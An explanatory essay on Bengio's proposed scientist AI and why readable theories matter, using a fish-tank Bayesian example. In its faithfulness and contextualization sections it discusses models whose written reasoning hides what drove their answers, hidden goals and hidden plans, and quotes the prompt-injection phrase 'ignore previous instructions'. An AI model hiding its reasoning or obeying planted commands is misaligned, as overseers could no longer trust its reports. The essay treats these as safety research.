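# Human-readable hypotheses for a scientist AI, in logic and natural language

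## What a readable theory is and why a scientist AI would need one

A scientist AI is a proposed AI that explains data with theories and answers questions from those theories, without goals of its own. Its best-known advocate, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, modelled it in *AI Scientists* on a theoretical physicist who reads everything, never runs an experiment and only proposes explanations for what others have observed. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) developed the idea into a research plan for a system with two parts: a world model, which generates theories to explain observations, and an inference machine, which gives the probability of an answer to a question. LawZero, the Montreal non-profit that Bengio founded in 2025 to build the system, intends to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's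 *How to keep AI in check?*.

The proposal requires theories to be made of statements that a person can read, in logic, code or ordinary language. A theory (used here interchangeably with "hypothesis") is a set of statements that explains data and implies predictions. A statement is a sentence, formula or piece of code that is either true or false of the world. For example, "Algae bloom in warm, lit tanks" is a statement, but "Hello!" is not, because nothing could make it false.

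Requiring each statement to be true or false lets a probability measure the chance that the statement is true. A language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, instead assigns a probability to each possible continuation of a text. "It will rain in Montreal" and "expect showers in Montreal" are different continuations, so the model has to divide its probability between them even though the same rain would make both true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates the alternative with a system that takes the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030 and returns the probability that it is true (0.05 in the example). Bengio and colleagues point out that multiplying such probabilities, each taken given that the earlier steps hold, gives the probability of a whole chain of argument, and that probabilities of wordings do not allow this.

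### Eight fish tanks

Suppose someone keeps eight fish tanks. For each tank, she notes whether the water is warm, whether a lamp lights it and whether it has snails, and then she watches for algae. There are three theories of when algae bloom. Theory A is "when the tank is warm and lit". Theory B is "when it is warm, lit and free of snails". Theory C is "when it is lit".

| Tank | Water | Light | Snails | Bloom | A predicts | B predicts | C predicts |
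|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | warm | lit | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | warm | lit | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 3 | warm | lit | yes | yes | yes | no (wrong) | yes |
| 4 | warm | unlit | no | no | no | no | no |
| 5 | cool | lit | no | no | no | no | yes (wrong) |
| 6 | cool | lit | yes | no | no | no | yes (wrong) |
| 7 | cool | unlit | no | no | no | no | no |
| 8 | warm | lit | yes | no | yes (wrong) | no | yes (wrong) |

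None of the three theories predicts every tank correctly. No rule built from these properties could, because tanks 3 and 8 match in every property she recorded, but only one of them bloomed. So the theories must allow for error. We assume each one predicts any given tank correctly with probability 0.9.

The likelihood of a theory is the probability of the observed data if the theory is true. Theory A gets seven tanks right and one wrong, so its likelihood is 0.9⁷ × 0.1, or 0.0478. Theory B misses a different tank but also gets seven right, so its likelihood is the same. Theory C gets five right and three wrong, so its likelihood is only 0.9⁵ × 0.1³, or 0.00059.

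The calculation combines fit with the prior, the probability a theory has before anyone looks at the data. In the scientist AI proposal, the prior depends on description length, the number of bits needed to write the theory in a chosen language. The prior halves with every extra bit, so simpler explanations start with a higher probability. Suppose each condition takes 2 bits, enough to pick one item from a menu of four. A has two conditions and takes 4 bits, so its prior is 1/2⁴, or 1/16. B takes 6 bits and has a prior of 1/64, and C takes 2 bits and has a prior of 1/4.

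Bayes' rule puts the halves together. The result is the posterior, the probability of a theory once the data are in:

posterior of a theory = (its likelihood × its prior) ÷ (the sum of likelihood × prior over all the theories)

For the tanks, the products are:

- A: 0.0478 × 1/16 = 0.00299
- B: 0.0478 × 1/64 = 0.00075
- C: 0.00059 × 1/4 = 0.00015

They add up to about 0.0039, and dividing each by that total gives posteriors of about 77% for A, 19% for B and 4% for C. A and B fit equally well, so A is four times as probable as B only because it is 2 bits shorter. C's prior is four times A's, but its two additional mistakes make its likelihood 81 times smaller than A's.

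### Why keep theories that are probably wrong

With A at 77%, it is tempting to drop the other two. But consider a new tank that is warm and lit and has snails in it. A and C both put the chance of a bloom at 90%. B puts it at 10%. Averaging the three, with each weighted by its posterior, gives

0.77 × 0.9 + 0.19 × 0.1 + 0.04 × 0.9 ≈ 0.75

This average, called the posterior predictive, is fifteen points below A's forecast. It should be lower, because the data have not established whether snails matter.

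A learner that looks only for the best fit could choose either A or B, since they have the same likelihood. If it chooses B and a bloom would kill the fish, it reports a 10% risk. An owner who accepts any risk under 20% then goes ahead with the tank, even though the risk given all the evidence is 75%. Bengio and colleagues argue that the usual ways of training neural networks invite this mistake, because the training objective lets the network put all its belief in one of several explanations that fit equally well. More data may not fix this. Bengio notes that even an infinite dataset will generally be compatible with many causal theories unless it includes experiments on every possible cause, and some experiments, such as moving the sun, are impossible.

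With three theories, the arithmetic can be done by hand. A problem of realistic size has too many theories to list, let alone sum over, so the plan relies on neural networks to approximate the calculation, even though the readable theories were supposed to improve on neural networks.

### The same knowledge as a list of numbers

Ordinary machine learning would predict blooms in the fish tanks without using any statements. A small neural network could turn the three properties into a list of, say, 64 numbers, called a latent vector, and compute the chance of a bloom from it. The vector carries information, but none of its numbers has a stated meaning. After training on the eight tanks, the network might predict just as A does, or more like B, and we couldn't tell which by looking at the 64 numbers.

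In this toy case, three yes-or-no properties make only eight kinds of tank, so the owner could run the network on all of them and write down the rule herself. With thirty properties there would be more than a billion kinds, and this approach would be impractical.

An owner who can read A, B and C can do several things that are hard to do with the vector. She can see that A and B differ over snails, so the next test worth setting up is another warm, lit tank with snails in it. She can object to a condition. She can also notice that nobody proposed "warm" on its own, which is a decent theory that gets six tanks right with a penalty of 2 bits. Adding it to the list would give it about 25% and lower A from 77% to 57%, because the posteriors are shares among only the theories that someone has proposed.

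LawZero hopes that readable theories will improve safety as well as convenience. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues describe a design in which predictions have to pass through an explicit causal model. They expect this to make any goals the system picked up in training harder to hide. The system is still under construction, and nobody has yet shown that this holds at scale.

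Requiring theories to be readable could make them less accurate, since neural networks predict extremely well with vectors that nobody can read. Bengio and colleagues respond that physicists and chemists write their theories in language that people understand, and that those theories explain a great deal of data. They concede that the theories mostly do this with the help of simulators and other tools that handle the heavy calculation. This response seems right, but its evidence comes from fields where people managed to find short theories. For fields where only fitting a large model to the data has worked so far, the argument is more speculative. It is that a good generator of theories would break the problem into many small mechanisms, each with few variables, and would use a block of raw parameters only as a last resort.

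Some answers would stay opaque even where the theories are clear. A physicist knows the equations for flowing water, but she judges where a splash will land by an intuition she probably could not put into words. Bengio and colleagues expect the inference machine to work like that some of the time. A person could then ask for increasingly detailed explanations, but the quick answer would come from the network.

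### Readable, faithful and auditable

So a system can hold a clear theory and still produce its answer some other way, which is why it is important to distinguish three properties. A theory is readable if a person can understand what it claims, and faithful if it determines the system's prediction. A system is auditable if a person can trace its conclusions to stated grounds and check them.

A system could print theory A beside every forecast while its network bases the forecasts on how close each tank stands to the window. Theory A would be readable, and might even be true, but it would play no part in the forecasts. Conversely, a network's complete list of weights determines its predictions exactly, but no one can read it.

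Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warned against conflating these. They also separated faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. In their example, a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation she takes to be the program's real reasoning. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, since she would be better off with none. She cannot catch the problem by reading more carefully, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge the explanation would not need one. For the same reason, Jacovi and Goldberg treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs proof, however interpretable the design looks.

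One way to get evidence that a forecast depends on the theory is to change the theory and see whether the forecast changes. If we delete "lit" from A, only "warm" remains, so the forecast for tank 4, which is warm and unlit, should change from no bloom to bloom. If it doesn't, the forecast did not come from the theory. One such test doesn't show whether the forecasts for other tanks depend on the theory, and Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that a strictly faithful explanation of a complex model will ever be found. They prefer to measure how faithful an explanation is, and for which inputs.

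A language model's written reasoning can leave out what determined its answer. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 12 models that write out their reasoning 498 multiple-choice questions and planted hints in them, such as an answer suggested by the user. When a hint changed a model's answer, the written reasoning acknowledged the hint from 39.7% of the time for the worst model to 89.9% for the best. The exact figures are uncertain, because three methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, but the problem appeared under all three. Those models don't have to base their answers on what they have written, whereas a scientist AI is supposed to. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, want the probabilities of the stated explanations to feed directly into the final prediction, but they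 concede that the network could still hold beliefs that are never stated.

Auditability is a separate requirement, and most of what it involves lies outside the theory. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines it by whether the data, decisions and processes behind a system are available, accessible and traceable, and points out that an outsider can evaluate a system against a standard even when its workings are opaque. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao and colleagues, 2026) requires a claim to specify the policy and version it refers to, the actions and period it covers, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for deciding whether it holds. "Our agent is safe" can't be audited because it specifies none of these.

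Zhao and colleagues write about what AI agents have done, but their conditions also apply to the tanks. "Theory A is well supported" is too vague to audit, but "Theory A has a posterior of 77%" can pass if the owner also provides the list of rival theories, the penalty of 2 bits per condition, the 0.9 allowance for error and the notebook recording the eight tanks, and says who kept the notebook.

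She would also have to show that the notebook is complete, because Zhao and colleagues ask for evidence that the records cover everything in scope. Suppose she forgot to record a ninth tank, which was warm and lit, had snails, and grew no algae. With that tank included, the probability of theory A falls to about 30% and that of B rises to 68%. A system working from the incomplete notebook would state theory A in plain English and actually use it in its forecasts, even though B is more probable given all nine tanks.

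## What existing safety proposals require of a readable theory

The fish-tank owner could read her theories, calculate with them and check them against her notebook. Several safety proposals would extend this arrangement to AI systems that reason about the whole world, but they differ in what people must be able to read. In LawZero's design, a neural network explains its predictions in sentences. In a proposal called learning the prior, people judge a text of background knowledge and make predictions from it themselves. A mathematical proof of safety is only as reliable as the model it uses, so guaranteed safe AI requires a model of the world that experts can inspect.

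### Statements whose probabilities multiply

In their 2025 plan, Bengio and colleagues require both theories and questions to consist of statements. A theory's statements must also form a causal model, which gives the direct causes of each thing it describes. In theory A, for example, warmth and light are the direct causes of a bloom.

Suppose the owner is worried about her fish and considers this argument:

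1. The tank will stay warm this week (probability 0.9).
2. Algae will bloom in it (0.9, if statement 1 is true).
3. The fish will run short of oxygen (0.9, if statements 1 and 2 are true).

The probability that all three statements are true is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73. The statements don't have to be independent, because each number already takes the earlier statements as given. A ten-step argument with the same confidence at every step would hold with a probability of only 0.35. The conclusion alone is at least as probable as the whole argument, because the fish could also run short of oxygen if a pump broke.

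The same product from a language model would give only the probability of the wording. Bengio and colleagues therefore plan to train a model that converts a passage into a probability distribution over sequences of statements, since many passages have more than one plausible meaning. The model would also convert statements back into text. They also want to score each explanation by the probability that all its statements are true together, so claims that are plausible individually but contradict one another would get a low score.

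The intended reader could be a person or another AI, and either could ask the system to justify any step of an explanation.

Bengio and colleagues admit that even with a readable theory, the answer to a particular question will generally remain uninterpretable, like the physicist's guess about the splash, because people rarely ask about an effect when they already know all its causes. It is easy to say how probable wet grass is if it has rained, but much harder to say how probable rain is if the grass is wet, because the calculation has to cover every other possible cause, such as snow, sleet and sprinklers, in all their combinations. A neural network would estimate the result.

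### Sentences as variables, theories as programs

The 2026 paper *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* turns this outline into definitions. Bengio and colleagues start with Boolean variables, which are either 1 (true) or 0 (false), and name each one with a sentence. "Tank 3 is warm" names a variable that equals 1 if tank 3 is warm. The system can also consider sentences combined with "and" and "not", such as "Tank 3 is warm and does not have snails". A query asks for the probability of one statement given another, such as "Tank 3 will bloom" given "Tank 3 is warm".

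These names make the variables readable. In an interview with the non-profit 80,000 Hours, Bengio said that earlier work on extracting a network's beliefs assumed the latent variables had no predefined meaning, so researchers didn't know where in the network to look. Naming variables with English sentences avoids part of that problem, provided that the system uses the sentences with the same meaning that readers give them. The 2026 paper assumes this.

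Next come the theories. A causal model gives each variable a set of direct causes, some random bits and a function that computes the variable's value from both. Theory A would look something like this:

bloom(tank) = warm(tank) AND lit(tank), reversed if exception(tank)

The random bits behave like fair coins, so we have to build the exceptions from coin flips. Ten flips have 1,024 equally likely results. If 102 of those count as exceptions, the rule fails just under 10% of the time, which matches the error we allowed the theories earlier.

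There are too many variables to list an equation for each, so the causal model is a program that takes the name of any variable and returns its equation. Bengio and colleagues also treat the program as the claim that all its equations hold, and give that claim its own Boolean variable. This lets the system assign a probability to theory A the same way it assigns one to "Tank 3 is warm".

Several theories can therefore be true at once. "Warm and lit" and "lit and warm" are different programs with the same content, so if one is true, so is the other. The posteriors of A, B and C added up to 100% only because we treated the three as mutually exclusive. Someone reading this system's list of theories would need to know which ones conflict, and the system has to learn which programs are equivalent. The data cannot always settle this. For example, a model in which an object's mass in kilograms determines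 its mass in pounds makes the same predictions as one in which the pounds determine the kilograms.

The definitions do not limit a program's length, although the prior favours short programs. A program that described everything would be far too long to read, even if each line were clear. Fornasiere and colleagues therefore refer to interpretable fragments of a world model. Most of the model would stay implicit in the network, and the system would write out the parts relevant to a question.

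### Who said it, and whether it is true

Most of the training data would be text, and people write many things that are false. LawZero therefore proposes contextualization, which means rewriting the data so that every record is marked as either a factual observation or a communication act. A factual observation is a direct measurement, the output of a program that someone has run, or a proven statement. Everything else becomes a communication act, which records that somebody said something, along with who, where and when.

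A thermometer reading of 26 degrees is a factual observation. If a shop's website claims that snails prevent algae, the system records "The shop's website stated in May that snails prevent algae", which is true even if snails make no difference. Whether snails prevent algae is a latent variable, which the system cannot observe directly and has to infer because it would help explain the data, including why the shop made the claim.

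The source of a claim can greatly affect how much it raises a probability. Suppose the probability that snails prevent algae is 20% at first. A careful laboratory would publish the claim with probability 0.9 if it were true and 0.1 if it were false. If the laboratory publishes it, the probability rises by Bayes' rule to 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.08), or 69%. The shop sells snails, so it would publish the claim with probability 0.9 if it were true and 0.6 if it were false. Its statement raises the 20% to only 27%. If ten other websites copy the shop's text without checking it, the probability stays at 27%, because they would have copied it whether or not the claim was true.

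Fornasiere and colleagues give the larger example of an internet filled with pages stating that the Earth is flat. An ordinary language model would learn to repeat the claim, but a model trained on contextualized data should mainly learn more about the people who write such pages. A web page containing the words "ignore previous instructions" would likewise enter the system as a record that someone wrote those words. Bengio and colleagues expect this to give some protection against hidden commands, but it would not stop an attacker who corrupted the contextualization step.

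The same device handles sentences that may not be true or false. Philosophers disagree about whether "torture is wrong" has a truth value, but "Agent A said that torture is wrong" clearly does. The system can therefore store the second sentence without taking a side on the first. Bengio and colleagues do not claim that the system would converge on moral truth, and their argument for its accuracy covers only claims that are definitely true or false.

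Outside mathematics and formal science, nearly all records would be communication acts, so the system would seldom see a factual statement about, say, psychology, and might never learn to handle one. To address this, Bengio and colleagues require that whenever a record reports that someone asserted X, the system must consider "X is true" as a possible explanation. This forces it to give X a probability in every subject that people write about. They assume that facts will usually explain the records better than purely social explanations, since one fact about a chemical compound can account for what many people write about it in many places. This is plausible for chemistry but seems less certain for subjects in which people mostly repeat each other. Bengio and colleagues list it among the assumptions to test.

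Someone also has to decide which statements count as facts. LawZero gives "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as an example of a factual statement, whereas the 2026 paper treats published scientific theories as communication acts and leaves their truth to be inferred. The two are compatible if the designers may classify well-established results as facts, which the paper allows for some scientific statements. But a false claim classified as a fact would get a probability of 1, because the mathematics is built on the assumption that every factual observation is true. An auditor would want to read these classifications as well as the theories.

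### The Predictor and the Explainer

The Predictor is the neural network that answers queries. Training should bring its answers as close as possible to the posterior, given the contextualized data. It can answer directly, which Bengio and colleagues compare to human intuition, or it can work with a second model called the Explainer. The Explainer proposes latent statements that might help with the question, and can arrange them in a chain or a graph. Only the Predictor estimates whether those statements are true.

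Take the new tank from earlier, which is warm and lit and has snails. The Explainer might propose "Snails prevent algae from blooming". Suppose the Predictor gives this a probability of 0.19, the posterior we found for theory B. It puts the chance of a bloom at 0.1 if the statement is true and 0.9 if it is false. The answer is then

0.19 × 0.1 + 0.81 × 0.9 ≈ 0.75

which is the average we got by weighting the three theories. Twenty latent statements would have more than a million combinations of true and false, so the system would sample some of them and average the results.

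If the Predictor were perfectly consistent, working through the smaller judgements would change nothing, because its direct answer would already be 0.75. A real network might answer 0.6 directly, even though its smaller judgements imply 0.75. The smaller judgements should often be easier to get right, and Bengio and colleagues compare this to a proof sketch, which can make someone more confident in a conjecture because each step is easier to assess than the whole. Bengio also told 80,000 Hours that this structured reasoning might make the system more capable than current models.

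Training would penalize the gap between 0.6 and 0.75. This penalty is the main reason to hope that the explanations would be faithful, since a rationale that sounds good but doesn't support its conclusion produces inconsistent probabilities. A person could then check samples of the Explainer's output for signs of trouble. If the best account of a prediction involved an agent pursuing a hidden plan, Bengio and colleagues expect that account to appear in the samples, as long as the system can put it into words.

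Fornasiere and colleagues argue that the Explainer, which generates explanations, doesn't need to be trustworthy. It may produce misleading or self-serving arguments because the Predictor, which estimates probabilities, checks them neutrally. Computer scientists have long used this division between an untrusted prover and a trusted verifier. But the check does more to protect the final probability than to keep the reader from being misled. If the Explainer proposed only reasons to expect a bloom, the Predictor could rate each one accurately and the owner would still get a one-sided picture.

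The proposals also differ somewhat on whether explanations are compulsory. Fornasiere and colleagues write that predictions must go through an interpretable causal model. In the 2026 paper, the Predictor may skip the Explainer and answer directly, and the paper says only that the system "can" return the latent statements to the user. Readable theories seem to have a smaller role here than in the 2025 plan, in which a world model generated theories and a second network learned from data simulated with them. The 2026 paper describes the Explainer as a way to make computation more efficient. Anyone who wanted readable grounds for a safety decision would have to require the Predictor to use the Explainer, which is slower than answering directly.

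### What exists so far

Much of this design is still a list of requirements. Bengio and colleagues describe what contextualized data must look like but give no finished algorithm for producing it. They argue that rewriting the data loses no information, because a system that had learned the probabilities of statements could in principle recover an ordinary language model's next-word predictions from them. They leave experiments to future work, including testing whether training achieves this in practice.

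Using neural networks to sample theories in proportion to their posterior probability is the part with the most experimental support. According to the 2025 plan, researchers had done this only in specific domains, with theories short enough that a network much smaller than those behind leading AI models could write them.

Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the first version would be rough. LawZero would further train an existing language model on contextualized data, hoping to show that it becomes more honest without becoming less capable. The mathematical safety guarantees would not apply to that version, because they require training from scratch.

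On its research page, LawZero describes the Scientist AI's predictions in the present tense as "transparent, auditable and verifiable". These are still goals, since none of the papers presented on the page reports a trained Predictor. The one experimental paper among them tests whether existing language models can tell when someone has disturbed their internal activity.

### Background knowledge that people judge

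In LawZero's design, training would work even if nobody read the theories. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made human readers part of the training procedure in *Learning the Prior* (2020). Beth Barnes explained his idea in 2021 under the name "imitative generalization".

Christiano was concerned with questions whose answers nobody can check. A model trained on checkable questions may learn a pattern that fails on the others. His proposal is to search for a text, usually written z, that contains background knowledge about the subject. The best text is the one with the highest score:

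score of z = log(how plausible people find z) + the sum of log(the probability people give to each known answer after reading z)

This is again the logarithm of prior times likelihood, but both parts now come from human judgement. Once the search has found a good text z, people use it to answer new questions, and a model learns to imitate their answers. People, rather than the model, therefore generalise from familiar cases to unfamiliar ones.

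If the owner's first three tanks stand on the top shelf and the other five stand below, "Tanks on the top shelf bloom" predicts all eight tanks correctly, while theory A gets one wrong. With the same 0.9 allowance for error, the shelf rule has nine times the likelihood of theory A. It is also shorter, with one condition rather than two, so the prior based on description length favours it by another factor of four. A system using that prior would prefer the shelf rule by 36 to 1. The owner knows that algae need light and that being on a particular shelf doesn't itself make them grow. If she instead starts with a prior that makes theory A 50 times as plausible as the shelf rule, the same data leave theory A ahead by more than 5 to 1.

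The score rewards readability, because a text that people cannot understand doesn't help them predict the known answers, however much information it contains. LawZero's training objective has no comparable term for whether a person understood anything. But a score that depends on people's judgment also inherits their errors, so a persuasive text could score well on plausibility while being wrong about the questions that nobody can check.

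Length is a more practical difficulty, because the background knowledge needed for a hard scientific question could fill more books than anyone could read. Christiano proposes letting a model represent the text implicitly and giving the human judges AI assistants that would break the evaluation into smaller questions. Each judge would then read only a small part and rely on the assistants for the rest, so the claim that people have judged the text would depend on how well this assisted process works.

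### World models that experts can inspect

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse, Bengio and colleagues have a different reason for wanting a readable theory. They want an AI system to come with a proof that it is safe. Such a proof requires a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects. A verifier then produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that others can check.

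Suppose an AI controls the heater in a fish tank, and the specification is that the water must never exceed 30 degrees. A verifier might use a world model, made up of equations for the heater, the water and the room, to prove that the controller always switches the heater off in time. Even if the proof is correct, the water could still overheat and kill the fish, because the equations leave out the possibility that the switch sticks. Checking the proof would not reveal this omission, so someone who understands heaters has to read the world model and notice what is missing.

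Dalrymple and colleagues therefore rank world models partly by how far people can check them. A black-box simulator learned from data ranks near the bottom, well below a causal model that human experts have fully audited, even if machine learning helped to write it. This requirement is stricter than LawZero's, because the experts need to inspect the whole model on which the proof depends, whereas a user of the Scientist AI would see only the fragments relevant to a question. The stricter requirement is easiest to meet in engineering, where the model can be limited to a small part of the world. The British research agency ARIA set up its Safeguarded AI programme to develop this kind of approach, and Bengio and colleagues also thank ARIA for supporting their 2026 paper.

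Bengio now sees a serious obstacle to the approach outside such settings. He told 80,000 Hours that a proof of complete safety needs a formula that equals 1 when harm occurs and 0 when it doesn't. He thinks writing one is essentially impossible for anything that involves people and society.

His alternative is to state the harm in ordinary language and let the system remain uncertain about what the sentence means. Suppose the rule is "Do not harm the fish", and the system assigns 80% probability to the reading that harm means only death and 20% to the reading that it also includes stress. A proposed change to the tank has a 1% chance of killing fish and a 40% chance of at least stressing them. The overall risk of breaking the rule is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.4, or about 9%. If the owner tolerates a risk of up to 5%, the system would refuse the change, although it would allow it if harm meant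 only death, since the risk would then be 1%.

This removes the need for a formula, but the owner gets a probability instead of a proof that the action is safe. That probability depends on the network giving reasonable weights to the possible readings. The designers must still choose which harm to name. Bengio and colleagues call that a very difficult question and leave it open, though they argue that an imperfect choice is good enough for a system that uses the description only to screen its outputs.

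## Choosing between logic, programs and natural language, and what each cannot express

Bengio gave up on a formula for harm and settled for an English sentence whose meaning the system would have to estimate. A similar choice comes up for every theory. Leaving aside the 10% allowance for error, theory A looks like this in four languages:

- Propositional logic: bloom1 if and only if (warm1 and lit1), then seven more formulas for tanks 2 to 8
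- First-order logic: for every x, Bloom(x) if and only if (Warm(x) and Lit(x))
- Code: `def bloom(tank): return tank.temperature > 24 and tank.lamp_on`
- English: "Algae bloom in warm, lit tanks"

### One theory in four languages

Propositional logic starts from basic statements, such as "tank 1 is warm", and joins them with "and", "or", "not" and "if". It cannot refer to tanks in general, so a ninth tank needs a ninth formula. But a computer can always work out what follows. The eight formulas contain 24 basic statements, which can be true or false in about 17 million combinations. A conclusion follows if it is true in every combination that fits the theory and the known facts. The formulas have an exact meaning, except that they don't define which temperatures count as warm.

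First-order logic adds variables such as x and the words "every" and "some", so one formula can cover all tanks, including those the owner hasn't bought yet. She can also describe relations between tanks, as in "every tank with algae received water from another tank with algae". The meaning is as exact as before, but the language has no general way to say "most tanks", and a computer can no longer always work out whether one statement follows from others.

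Code is good at describing processes. A loop could double the algae on each day that a tank is warm and lit, which would be awkward to write in logic. Running the program gives an exact prediction, if it stops. The programmer also has to choose a number for "warm", such as 24 degrees, which the logical formulas left undefined. But the function needs the temperature and the state of the lamp as inputs. If the owner knows only that a tank bloomed, she can deduce from the logical formula that its lamp was on, but she can't get this from the function. She would need a second function, or a probabilistic program, which makes random choices for whatever is unknown.

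English can express everything the other three languages can, along with reasons, exceptions and doubts, but it is less precise. The sentence about algae could mean that every warm, lit tank blooms, or only that most do, and "warm" is vague. It also leaves open whether cool tanks stay clear. We assumed that they do when we filled in the table of predictions. Without that assumption, the sentence gives no prediction for tanks 4 to 7. A person or a language model has to settle on a reading before anyone can calculate what follows from the sentence.

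LawZero's 2026 design combines programs with natural language by writing theories as programs whose variables have English names. The code defines exactly how the variables depend on one another, but the meaning of each variable is only as precise as its name.

### Why expressive languages are hard to reason with

In *A Fundamental Tradeoff in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, Levesque and Brachman (1985) studied systems that answer questions from stored sentences. Such a system has to decide whether the stored sentences entail a new one, meaning that the new one must be true if they all are. They argued that the more a language can express, the harder this decision becomes.

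Their explanation is that an expressive language lets people leave things unsaid. The owner's notebook is a table with a definite entry for every tank, so she can count the warm tanks. In first-order logic she could also write "tank 4 or tank 5 has a broken heater" or "some tank has snails", without saying which. This is useful when she doesn't know, but a program reasoning from her notes may have to consider each possibility separately. In their lecture slides, Brachman and Levesque (2005) point out that 30 either-or statements give about a billion cases. Cleverer methods often avoid most of these cases, but even for propositional logic, nobody has found one that is fast in the worst case, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

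In full first-order logic, no method, however slow, can decide every question of entailment. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved this independently in 1936. The reason is that first-order sentences can describe a computer running a program. One sentence gives the contents of the memory at the start, and others say how the contents at each step determine those at the next. The conclusion "at some step, the program stops" follows from these sentences exactly when the program does stop. So a method that decided every entailment could also determine whether any given program ever stops, which no method can do for all programs.

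No method can determine, for every program, whether it eventually stops or runs forever. Suppose a program H could. Someone could then write a program D that runs H on D itself, then runs forever if H predicts that D stops, and stops if H predicts that D runs forever. H is wrong about D either way, so H cannot exist.

If a conclusion follows from the premises, a computer that searches through all possible proofs will eventually find a proof of it. If it doesn't follow, the search may never end, and the user has no general way to tell whether it will.

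Theory A avoids this problem because it mentions only properties of single tanks, and a known method settles every question of that kind. Once a theory can also use relations between two things, such as "drains into", no method can settle every question. In *The Tractability of Subsumption in Frame-Based Description Languages* (1984), Brachman and Levesque found that small changes to a much simpler language, designed for describing categories, could make inference intractable. Switching to English would not help, since English can express whatever first-order logic can.

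How much this matters depends on how long we can wait for an answer. A mathematician with an open problem might let a program run for months, but a robot that needs to know whether it is raining can't. We could stop the program after a minute and have it answer "unknown". Levesque and Brachman disliked this option because the answers would then depend on how the program searches, not only on what the sentences mean. They were more interested in restricting the language. A database permits no either-or statements. The programming language Prolog permits rules like "if a tank is warm and lit, it blooms", but not rules that conclude "it blooms or it smells". Most programs that learn rules from examples search for rules of the form Prolog permits.

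Doyle and Patil argued in 1991 that restricting a representation language to guarantee fast inference leaves it too weak for general use, and that worst-case running time is a poor measure of a system's usefulness.

Bengio and colleagues keep an expressive language and let a neural network estimate the answers. Levesque and Brachman distrusted this kind of inexact reasoning, but Bengio and colleagues expect the estimates to approach the correct probabilities as computing power grows. Until then, the amount of computation a theory requires would affect the probability the network assigns to it. The equations of quantum physics apply to large molecules, but working out their consequences takes so much computation that the network would do it badly. It would therefore underestimate how well the equations explain the data and give more weight to the rougher theories of chemistry. For still larger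 systems, it would give the most weight to biology. Human scientists do much the same, but the theory with the highest estimated probability might then be the easiest to calculate with rather than the most accurate.

A more expressive language also makes theories harder to find. *Toward Universal and Interpretable World Models for Open-ended Learning Agents* (Da Costa, 2024) describes earlier agents that learned simplified Atari games by searching for a program that explained each one. The agents learned about as efficiently as people, but the number of possible programs was extremely large even for these games. The researchers had also supplied a programming language that was known to be able to express the right program, and nobody can be sure of that outside a game.

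### Knowledge that resists short statement

Some knowledge is hard to state in any of the four languages. Most people can recognize a friend's face in a crowd but cannot say how. The philosopher Michael Polanyi used this example in the 1960s to introduce what he called tacit knowledge. A description such as "brown eyes, narrow chin" fits thousands of people, and nobody has written a short set of rules that recognizes faces reliably.

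Predicting a protein's shape is difficult for a different reason. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds up, and physicists can write down the equations that govern the folding, but calculating a shape from them takes far too long for most proteins. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold instead predicts shapes with a neural network containing millions of learned numbers. So we have a readable theory of folding, but the accurate predictions come from the neural network.

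A scientist AI could handle such cases by placing a learned predictor inside a readable theory. Suppose a camera replaces the owner's inspection of her tanks. The AI could keep Theory A and add the line "a tank has bloomed if `looks_green(photo)` returns true", where `looks_green` is a neural network. The owner could read how warmth and light lead to a bloom and test the network on photographs, but she couldn't read how it recognizes algae.

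This is the last resort that Bengio and colleagues hope to avoid, and we can estimate how strongly the prior would discourage it. A small network with a million parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes 16 million bits, compared with 4 bits for theory A. Suppose it answers yes-or-no questions about photographs and is right 99% of the time. Each answer then improves its fit by about 0.92 bits on average over guessing by coin flip, so it would need to answer roughly 17 million questions to make up for its length.

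Companies have collections of photographs much larger than this. If nobody finds a short theory of what algae or faces look like, the network will eventually have the higher posterior probability as well as the higher accuracy. Nobody knows how many subjects have undiscovered short theories, so nobody knows how often the last resort would be needed.

### What readable models cost in accuracy

Bengio and colleagues argue that a theory made of small causal mechanisms could predict at least as well as a single large network trained directly on the data, partly because separating causes should help when circumstances change. They report no experiment that tests this, so the evidence has to come from simpler models.

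The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that it is a myth that accurate models must be opaque. Her claim mainly concerns data in tables with meaningful columns, such as age or income. One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict reoffending. It takes more than 130 inputs but is no more accurate than three if-then rules about age and past crimes. With so many inputs, more than half of all forms will contain a mistake if clerks mistype just 1% of the entries.

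Rudin also worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. The larger gains came from reading the models, noticing problems in the data and correcting them. A benchmark that gives every method the same fixed dataset cannot measure this benefit of readable models.

Recent benchmarks mostly show that requiring a readable model reduces predictive performance only slightly on tabular data, but what counts as readable is open to question. Krishnamoorthy (2026) compared six methods in *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data*. The table gives results for five of them on 24 real datasets. AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one. The last column counts the parts someone would have to inspect.

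| Method | What it consists of | AUC | Parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | thousands of branches in decision trees | 0.909 | 3,051 |
| Explainable boosting machine | a lookup table for each variable and some pairs | 0.908 | 2,278 |
| XGBoost | thousands of branches in decision trees | 0.908 | 1,674 |
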